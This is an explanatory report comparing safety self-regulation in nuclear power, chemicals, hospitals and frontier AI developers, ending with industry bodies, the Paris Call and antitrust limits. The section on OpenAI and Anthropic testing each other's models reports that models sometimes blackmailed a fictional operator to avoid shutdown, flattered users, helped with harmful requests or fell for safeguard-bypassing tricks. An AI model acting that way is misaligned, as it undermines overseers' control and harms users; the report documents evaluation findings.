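King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Federal law requires such plants to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. King and Lenox used 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout. To give the more dangerous ones more weight, they divided the amount of each chemical released by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, so 10 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counts as 10, while 10,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold counts as 2.

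They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and branch of the industry, and compared this with what the plant released. Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began. They also improved more slowly afterwards, relative to other companies in the same line of business.

This second finding is uncertain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test depended heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members did. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership helped, but they could not be sure that it did harm.

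Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, and most of that acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have contributed by drawing campaigners' attention to companies outside it.

The main difficulty in all such comparisons is that companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution are more likely to join, their slow progress will make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. The programme then also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. If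 pollution there rises or falls compared with similar plants, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

The method assumes that Dow does not take cleaner equipment it developed for New Jersey and install it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks and found no sign of a problem, but such checks can't prove the assumption right.

The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical decline. An earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, had found no significant average effect. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore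 stronger than the evidence that the programme increased pollution.

The programme also covered safety, and in a separate paper the same year, the two economists found that membership did reduce industrial accidents. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because explosions are expensive for them and impossible to hide, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on other people.

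The association replaced its codes in the early 2000s with a new management system and began to require outside certification. It also added a compulsory security programme with outside checks, as a defender of the scheme stressed in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Both pollution studies use data from before these changes, so they are evidence against relying on companies to assess themselves, but they don't show whether certification solved the problem. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without showing that the company pollutes less.

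### What made the difference?

Nuclear and chemical companies both believed that an accident at one company could harm the rest of its industry, so that belief alone can't explain why the nuclear programme was so much stricter.

| | Nuclear operators and INPO | Chemical companies and Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident could threaten the future of every reactor | An accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, but customers still needed its products |
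| Members | 22 in 2025, mostly using similar reactors | About 180 in 2000, making many different products, with many more companies outside |
| Inspection | Visiting teams, ratings and constant monitoring | Companies assessed themselves |
| Sanctions | Criticism by other chief executives, higher insurance costs, appeals to the board and suspension | Gentle pressure, with expulsion possible but unused |
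| State backing | A regulator that works with INPO and can close a plant | Pollution laws, but no regulator enforcing the codes |
| Political role | Does not campaign for the industry | The association also lobbies for its members |

Shared fate needs help from sanctions because an operator that pays for a precaution gets only part of the benefit. Suppose one of 22 operators could take a precaution that costs $5 million a year and, by making an accident less likely, saves each operator an average of $2 million a year. The industry would benefit by $44 million a year, but the operator paying for the precaution would lose $3 million overall. It would rather be a free rider and hope that the others are careful.

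Now suppose the operator's insurance will cost $4 million more if it does nothing. Taking the precaution is then $1 million cheaper than not taking it. The other operators also have a reason to pay for the inspectors who make this possible, because each gains $2 million when a careless member improves. Shared fate mainly gives companies a reason to watch one another, and they can act on it only if they can see what the others are doing and make carelessness expensive.

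A very large company may take precautions without any such threat. King and Lenox argue that a firm like DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it might pay for improvements even if other firms benefit without contributing. They found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, but so were dirtier ones, and the programme had no good way to tell the two kinds apart.

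King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from well-informed outsiders. They cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which INPO's members knew might intervene if they ignored their peers. Peach Bottom supports this view. Even so, the two industries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Inspection and sanctions seem the most likely explanations, because they eventually worked on Philadelphia Electric and Responsible Care lacked them. Nuclear operators were also few and similar, which probably made it easier to agree on standards and to find inspectors who understood another company's plant.

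Lobbying may also be part of the explanation. An association that lobbies for an industry can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, whether or not the members become safer. INPO has left lobbying to others, so its own reputation depends much more directly on how well plants perform.

### An INPO for offshore oil

The oil industry could choose between these models after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A presidential commission heard from INPO officials that August. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said it might propose a similar body for oil companies, alongside strong federal regulation. The commission later recommended a private organisation that would develop and enforce standards of excellence.

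It wanted this organisation to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute because the institute also lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. The centre shares lessons and promotes outside audits of companies' safety systems, which goes further than the early version of Responsible Care did. But it lacks the separation from lobbying that INPO's founders thought essential.

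Oil companies would have found INPO's model difficult to adopt in any case, because they compete for drilling rights around the world, work in very different conditions and rely on contractors for much of the dangerous work. A blowout at one company's well can halt drilling for the rest, as happened when the government suspended deepwater drilling in 2010. But the suspension lasted only months, and the companies could earn money elsewhere in the meantime. Nuclear utilities could not do the same, because they could not move their reactors.

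## What have hospitals gained by sharing safety work?

An accident at one nuclear plant can threaten all the others, but hospitals are much less exposed to each other's mistakes. When one hospital gives a patient a fatal infection, people do not stop going to hospital, and a competitor nearby may gain patients. A written account of a mistake can also become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a hospital reason not to write one, let alone share it.

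Hospitals can still gain by sharing. A rare error may happen only once in several years at any one hospital, so its staff can't see a pattern. They also can't tell whether their death rate is unusually high without knowing the rates at other hospitals. Preventing complications also saves money, although insurers may keep part of the saving.

### How the law protects safety data

The US Congress tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally registered body that studies them. Lawyers generally cannot obtain this material or use it in court, except in some criminal cases. The Act also forbids a hospital to punish an employee who reports in good faith.

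The protection does not cover a patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use it to sue. But the patient can't see the hospital's own analysis of what went wrong. For AI companies that fear lawsuits, a law like this might therefore be a better fit than aviation's reporting schemes.

More than 100 patient safety organisations (PSOs) now exist. *The Child Health PSO at 10 Years* (Levy, Conrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one for children's hospitals, whose members all study individual cases together. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a federal inspector found in 2019 that nearly all general hospitals working with a PSO thought it was beneficial. Of these, 80% said its analyses had helped prevent similar incidents. But these hospitals had chosen to take part, and their opinions don't show how many patients avoided harm.

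### Heart surgeons in northern New England

Some hospitals had begun to share results long before the Act. In 1987, heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont began to collect their own figures after the federal government published death rates among patients in Medicare, its insurance programme for older people. The surgeons studied bypass operations, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery, and adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were.

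*The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* (Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the first 3,000 or so operations, adjusted death rates ranged from 2.3% to 5.7% between hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% between surgeons. Some of the spread among surgeons was probably chance. The region's 23 surgeons averaged roughly 130 operations each, so a few deaths more or fewer would have changed a surgeon's ranking a lot.

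In 1990 and 1991 the group gave hospitals and surgeons regular reports on their results, trained staff in methods of improving care, and arranged for teams to visit one another's hospitals. The reports did not name individual surgeons. The group's evaluation, *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality* (1996), covers the next 6,488 operations. There were 74 fewer deaths than expected, a reduction of 24%, or about one fewer death for every 88 operations.

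The evaluation had no control group, and surgeons elsewhere were improving too. In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, Ghali, Ash and colleagues studied all 12 hospitals that did such operations in neighbouring Massachusetts, apart from one for military veterans. The state had no programme for reporting surgical results, yet its death rate fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.3% in 1994. Adjusted for patients' illnesses, the fall was 42%. Deaths among Medicare patients followed a generally similar path nationwide.

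Massachusetts surgeons may have learned from their neighbours, and the comparison would then understate the group's effect. But that can hardly explain a similar trend across the United States, so the 24% is better read as the total improvement in northern New England than as the amount due to sharing.

The later record has the same weakness. Iribarne and colleagues followed 67,942 patients and found that deaths fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients were becoming riskier to operate on. They credit the group, to which they belong, for the fall. But 1.8% was also the national rate in 2017, so by then the region's patients were no more likely to survive than patients elsewhere, at least before adjusting for how ill the patients were.

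### Michigan's intensive care units

A central line is a thin tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to deliver drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates that these lines caused 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units. Treating a patient with such an infection cost $45,000 on average.

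Pronovost's team at Johns Hopkins University worked with Michigan's hospital association to reduce the number. Units with 85% of the state's intensive care beds joined. Their checklist had five items:

1. Wash your hands.
2. Clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
3. Wear a sterile gown, mask and gloves, and cover the patient with a sterile sheet.
4. Avoid inserting the line in the groin if possible.
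5. Remove lines the patient no longer needs.

Researchers already knew all of this, and the project put much of its effort into getting people to do it. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work and stocked a cart with everything needed to insert a line. Nurses had authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Before the letter, 19% of the hospitals included it in their kits for inserting lines, and six weeks after it, 64% had chlorhexidine on their carts.

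Pronovost and colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a line in place for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. A typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in a quarter, so this was a fall from one or two infections to none. The average rate, raised by a few units with high rates, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months. This was a drop of 82%, but the estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. Infections stayed low for another 18 months, according to AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety.

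Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They had no figures from units outside the project, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no data from before it began. Nurses were supposed to check each insertion, but the researchers lacked the resources to observe any themselves, so they could not say how closely doctors followed the checklist. They also couldn't separate the checklist's effect from that of everything that accompanied it.

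### Why it worked in Michigan

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that popular accounts gave the checklist too much credit, and that the project worked largely because it made the units into a community whose members cared what the others thought. Up to 500 people attended its residential workshops, where staff described their failures as well as their successes. Each hospital received its own infection rate alongside anonymous figures for the rest. Many teams posted their rates on a noticeboard, and some gave up their anonymity to discuss the results with others.

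The stories mattered as well as the figures. Many intensive care staff had thought these infections were an unavoidable part of the job. The organisers told them about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They then showed that some units had far fewer infections than others, which made it hard to keep believing the infections were unavoidable.

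The project also had what Dixon-Woods and colleagues call "hard edges". If a unit did not send in its data, the organisers contacted the hospital's chief executive and could ask the unit to leave, though no unit left. Nurses could telephone the organisers if a doctor refused to follow the checklist. No nurse made that call, but some found that threatening to was enough. A few doctors rang to complain that the project was stirring up a revolution among nurses.

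These sanctions were much milder than those of nuclear operators, who can raise a careless member's insurance costs. They may have been enough because the project required little. Doctors had to accept correction from nurses, and a team leader had to give up about a tenth of their working time, but no hospital had to turn away patients.

Two of this explanation's five authors, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, had run the project, and the group developed the theory afterwards from their recollections. No researcher observed the units during the project to see whether peer pressure changed what people did.

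### England's attempt to match Michigan

England tried to repeat the result between April 2009 and March 2011. Nearly every intensive care unit in the country took part in the programme, called Matching Michigan. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the rate Michigan had reached.

Units joined the programme in four groups, one after another, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison to test whether the programme had caused the fall. Each new group started with an infection rate about as low as the previous group had reached in the programme. If the programme had caused the fall, a group's rate should have stayed high until it joined. Infections that patients had caught before intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace.

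The comparison was imperfect because waiting units could read the programme's advice on a public website and may have tried harder knowing their turn was coming. England had also been working to reduce hospital infections for years.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, did the kind of fieldwork that had been missing in Michigan. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17, one had transformed its practice because of the programme, five had built on earlier progress, and 11 attributed little of what they did to the programme.

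| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and regular calls throughout | Two training events, then online meetings that few attended |
| Recommended steps | New to the units as a checklist | Government policy since 2007 |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided for itself |
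| Average rate at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group |

Many English staff saw the programme as another order from above, and some suspected that officials would use the data to shame them. One consultant said the only new advice was to wear a hat. At another unit, someone crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Only eight of the 17 units understood that a nurse was supposed to fill in the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, and only two always used it that way.

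Staff in the unit that changed most had been surprised to learn that its infection rate was high. A young consultant insisted that senior doctors follow the same rules as everyone else and had a nurse watch them do it. Infections fell to zero. Elsewhere, staff who received bad figures sometimes decided the data must be wrong.

Many English units probably copied the checklist without the community that made it work. That can't be the full explanation, because England reached Michigan's infection rate without that community. The programme may have had little to add, since earlier campaigns had already spread its main ideas, and even the two units outside the programme were using most of the recommended steps. It did leave most of the units in the fieldwork with a system for counting infections. A collaboration set up in 2011 later built national surveillance, and *Bloodstream Infections in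 Critical Care Units in England* reports the results.

### Children's hospitals that agree not to compete on safety

Solutions for Patient Safety is a network of American and Canadian children's hospitals that grew from 33 members in 2011 to more than 150. Members pay an annual fee, follow agreed steps to prevent particular harms, and report their results every month. *Impact of a Pressure Injury Prevention Bundle* describes one of the network's principles as a commitment by senior leaders not to compete with one another on safety. The network believes that "putting aside competition" will help members reach their goals faster.

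Some members give up more than others by making this promise. A children's hospital in Ohio loses few patients to one in Oregon, so neither gives up much by sharing. But some of the network's researchers work in Cincinnati, Cleveland and Columbus, which are all in Ohio, and hospitals that close together could plausibly use a better safety record to attract patients.

The network first aimed to cut a set of common harms by 40% in two years. An evaluation of the early members appeared in 2017. Cincinnati Children's James M. Anderson Center for Health Systems Excellence described the reduction in harm as dramatic. But the hospitals had all volunteered, and the evaluation did not compare them with hospitals outside the network.

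A more careful evaluation in 2022 covered 99 hospitals and eight kinds of harm, from one year before each hospital adopted the network's methods to three years after. It accounted for improvement already under way. Suppose a hospital had 50 falls one year and was on course for 45 the next. If it then joined and had 40, the evaluation would credit the network with preventing five falls, not ten.

By this standard, rates of three of the eight harms improved. Central-line infections and falls that caused at least moderate injury dropped as soon as hospitals adopted the methods, and harm from drugs declined faster each month after adoption than before. For the other five, the researchers found no clear gain beyond the existing trend. Hospitals that joined early improved more than those that joined late, perhaps because the late joiners had already learned some of the methods.

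In a press release carried by PR Newswire (2022), the network said the study supported the view that the federal programme behind it was "highly effective". The researchers advised some caution about crediting it with all the improvement. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. The study tested for both an immediate drop and a faster decline in each of eight harms, giving 16 chances to find an improvement. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be about one in three, but the chance of finding three would be less than 1%. The study still can't rule out that hospitals made other changes when they joined.

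It is also unclear which part of the network's work helps. AHRQ PSNet's *The relationship between high-reliability practice and hospital-acquired conditions* (2021) summarises a survey of 25 member hospitals. Hospitals with a stronger safety culture had less harm. Better scores for leadership or improvement methods made no detectable difference, but a survey of only 25 hospitals could easily have missed an effect.

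### Borrowing aviation's joint team

In 2009 Pronovost, Goeschel and others proposed that American medicine copy the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and the regulator choose safety measures together. AHRQ PSNet's *Reducing health care hazards* (2009) describes their plan for a Public Private Partnership to Promote Patient Safety, which would coordinate a national agenda. Three years earlier, Pronovost and colleagues had complained that American patient safety efforts were fragmented and had few large successes.

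Hospitals would find the aviation model hard to follow. Aviation's team started from detailed investigations of a small number of crashes, whereas hospitals harm patients in many ways and often disagree about whether a death was avoidable. The Michigan project could measure its results only because Congress had already paid for a national system for counting infections and hospitals had trained staff to use it. Pronovost and colleagues point out that nothing similar existed for most other dangers to patients.

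The remedies differ too. A terrain warning system works on every flight once an airline has fitted it, but a hand-washing rule depends on thousands of people remembering it several times a day, often when they are busy and their seniors are setting a bad example. A national team could therefore choose the right measures for hospitals and still see little change on the wards.

### Too many measures

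Hospitals also have too much of some kinds of safety work. *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* notes that many public measures of safety have spread without an agreed way to judge a hospital's overall progress. These measures have been of limited use for helping patients choose a hospital or for telling whether hospitals are getting safer.

England's infection campaigns show how such schemes accumulate. Hospitals had to report one type of bloodstream infection from 2001 and a bowel infection from 2004. A government programme on infections followed in 2005, new inspection powers in 2006 and a voluntary safety campaign in 2008. In 2009 some hospitals began to lose income if they could not prove they were following the rules. When Matching Michigan started that year, many staff regarded it as one more data collection exercise. Some asked why it targeted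 a problem they thought they had solved, when pneumonia in patients on ventilators was getting less attention.

Each scheme also takes up staff time. The Michigan project asked every unit for a team leader who could spend about 10% of their time on it. Across 103 units, that is about ten full-time jobs, not counting the doctors, executives and data staff who took part. A unit that joined five such projects would need half of a nurse manager's time. This may be worthwhile if each project prevents a different harm, but much less so if several collect the same figures in slightly different forms.

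Using a single measure does not guarantee comparable results either. Matching Michigan gave every unit the same guidance but accepted two definitions of an infection. When its organisers checked 17 units, they found that some took eight times as many blood samples per patient as others. A unit that rarely tests will find fewer infections, and may look safer than one that tests more often.

### What the controlled studies support

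The best evidence that Michigan's methods work comes from a randomised trial in 45 intensive care units at 35 American hospitals. One group started in March 2007 and the other in October. By the last three months of the year, infections had fallen from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the second. The second group later got below 1 as well. A separate study, which Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite in their work on England, compared 95 hospitals in the wider Michigan project with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, but the difference in deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant.

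The trial is good evidence for the combination of a checklist, training and teamwork. It is much weaker evidence about cooperation between competitors, because all 35 hospitals belonged to two healthcare systems, and a parent organisation can tell its hospitals to work together. The children's network is a better test of voluntary sharing among separate institutions. Its gains were real for some harms but hard to detect for others.

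Sharing seems to help most when hospitals know how to prevent a particular harm, can count it reliably and are not yet taking the steps that prevent it. Michigan hospitals met all three conditions in 2004, but many English units were already taking those steps in 2009. To test the effect of sharing itself more directly, researchers could give every hospital the same checklist and training but let only half, chosen at random, compare results and visit one another.

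## How far do competing AI developers cooperate on safety?

Frontier developers compete more directly than most of the hospitals that share infection data. They sell similar products to the same customers, and a company that holds a model back for safety reasons may lose business to one that doesn't. They have still cooperated, mostly by sharing information or making public promises. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies went further and said that AI development should slow down, though agreeing on how to slow it has proved harder.

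### Warnings between members of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for joint work on safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members use it to compare methods, such as ways of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also set up a fund for outside safety researchers, which started with just over $10 million.

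In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse or attack them, and new abilities that could endanger the public. If one company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt may work on a competitor's model. A quick warning lets the competitor block it before anyone else tries it.

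Sharing warnings is fairly easy, because the company that gives one loses little and may get a useful one in return. It would be harder to share an embarrassing failure, such as a safeguard that the company's staff had switched off by mistake. The Forum does not inspect its members, so a company can keep such a failure to itself. Members exchange warnings in private, which keeps dangerous details from spreading, but outsiders can't tell how many warnings there have been or whether any stopped an attack.

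### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Neither shared its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model works), and customers could already use all six models.

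| What the testers looked for | Who tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often but got more answers wrong |
| Resistance to tricks that get round safeguards | OpenAI | The Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or plan attacks |
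| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had this problem to some degree |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | Models from both companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional operator to avoid a shutdown |

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. It had no commercial reason to publish that finding, which makes it more believable. The companies warned against reading the results as a ranking, because each knew its own models much better than the other's. Testing each other's models still provided a useful second check, because each company's testers had tools and habits that the other's lacked.

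The tests did not oblige either company to fix what the other found, delay a release or repeat the exercise. Their rivalry also nearly interfered with the tests. In late July, about a month before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow safety testing.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 covers far more than these two arrangements and includes governments as well as companies. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on it.

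Counts of the signers differ because the list changed. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, with a note that others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI was on the first list but not the second.

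*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The agreement therefore lacks two of the most important developers and the two countries that lead in AI.

Developers that signed the declaration promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting a model down, even during training or while only their own staff are using it. Other promises give them more discretion. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration does not specify who decides when that is. They will publish evaluation results in a common format, but can keep sensitive findings private. On serious incidents, they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

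The signers also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could matter a lot in a country with demanding standards, but it adds nothing where there are none. The French Center for AI Safety complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The declaration is less than a month old, so there is little evidence yet of its effect. The signers agreed to create a shared public repository of tests and results, and doing so would be an early sign of progress.

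### Amodei's call to slow down

Two months before the Paris meeting, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei had long hoped that companies would compete to be safest, but had become convinced over the previous few months that this was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The essay appeared on 12 September, days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

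ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, sets out Amodei's main proposals. Frontier developers would give independent evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. They would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the most feasible of these agreements was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still.

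Amodei argued that slowing AI development from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. That depends on how large a company's lead is and whether its competitors slow down too. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that keeps working at full speed. If the leader cuts its pace by a quarter, the rival catches up in 6/0.25 = 24 months. If it cuts its pace by half, the rival catches up in 12 months. A leading company can therefore slow down modestly by itself for a while and stay ahead, but to slow down a lot or for long, it needs its competitors to slow down too.

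Anthropic committed to the proposal on outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would have desks, entry badges and company laptops, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes their access as permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

People who work inside a company can notice things that a test of a finished model would miss, such as staff ignoring a warning or skipping a check to meet a deadline. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, outside engineers working alongside each shift reported that operators were asleep. But those engineers could report to a regulator with the power to close the plant. The value of embedded evaluators will depend on what they may publish, whom they can tell, and whether the company can remove them for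 criticising it.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slower pace. But Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work. President Trump called the fears a hoax, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, called the predictions irresponsible.

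### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a joint standards body before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Hassabis had publicly suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The body he proposed would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

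The companies first wanted the federal government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint body, but the order stalled after Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly opposed new rules. This account is from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the order had too little support within the administration.

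On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four functions:

- support for outside testing of models before release;
- rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- standards that spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises;
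- qualifications for independent auditors.

The planners had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the working group think it has too few resources for the job. A second set of tests would add little unless it used different methods from the government's.

The companies were also still choosing leaders. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 names Beth Barnes of METR among the possible scientific advisers, though the companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Barnes knows the work well, but if she became an adviser, METR might need approval as an auditor from a body that its founder advises.

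Membership is also an open question. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers could come under the standards later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the authority. The most capable models probably pose the greatest danger, which is a reason to start with them. But a threshold based only on capability could miss a less capable open model that is easier to misuse because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't recall the copies.

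The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it was apparently still a plan in early December.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA is a private non-profit, but much of its power comes from federal law. Almost every American brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join, and more than 3,000 are members. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes violators. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them misleading information.

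FINRA can also expel a firm, which usually puts it out of business because it can no longer deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

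| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | No law requires it, and the planners had not settled who could join |
| Rules | Writes them, with the SEC's approval | Would write standards without a government body to approve them |
| Inspection | Examines firms itself | Would support outside tests and might run its own |
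| Fines | Yes | Powers not set out |
| Expulsion | Yes, and it usually closes the firm | Powers not set out, and a developer could still sell its models |
| Federal oversight | The SEC | None planned |

The planned body would therefore write standards, as FINRA does, but without compulsory membership or federal supervision. Nobody has said whether it will be able to fine or expel members. The companies could give it some of these powers by contract, for example by agreeing in advance to pay fines, but a member that disliked a ruling could still leave.

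INPO, the nuclear operators' body, became a strict self-regulator without a law requiring firms to join, though an insurer and a federal regulator back it. Large customers or insurers could similarly back AI safety standards by refusing to deal with developers that have not met them.

Even FINRA's powers don't guarantee that it will detect fraud. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC supervised Bernard Madoff's brokerage for many years without uncovering his fraud.

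### Why agreeing on tests is different from agreeing to slow down

A self-regulatory body for AI also has to comply with antitrust law, which protects competition. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Because the ban applies only to agreements, Anthropic would not break it by deciding alone to delay a model, even if it hoped OpenAI would do the same.

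Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without listening to excuses. These include agreements to fix prices, share out customers or restrict how much they produce. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which works roughly as follows:

1. Whoever is suing shows that the agreement does substantial harm to competition, for example by raising prices or holding back better products.
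2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making products easier to compare.
3. The other side can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.
4. If that reply fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Suppose three developers agree to run the same test of their models' knowledge of biological weapons and to publish the scores. Each still chooses its own prices and release dates, and customers learn more about what they are buying. A court would probably accept this. If the three instead agreed not to release a more capable model for six months, customers would have to wait for a better product, and no company could win them over by releasing one first. This looks much more like a limit on production, and a court might condemn it without a full analysis.

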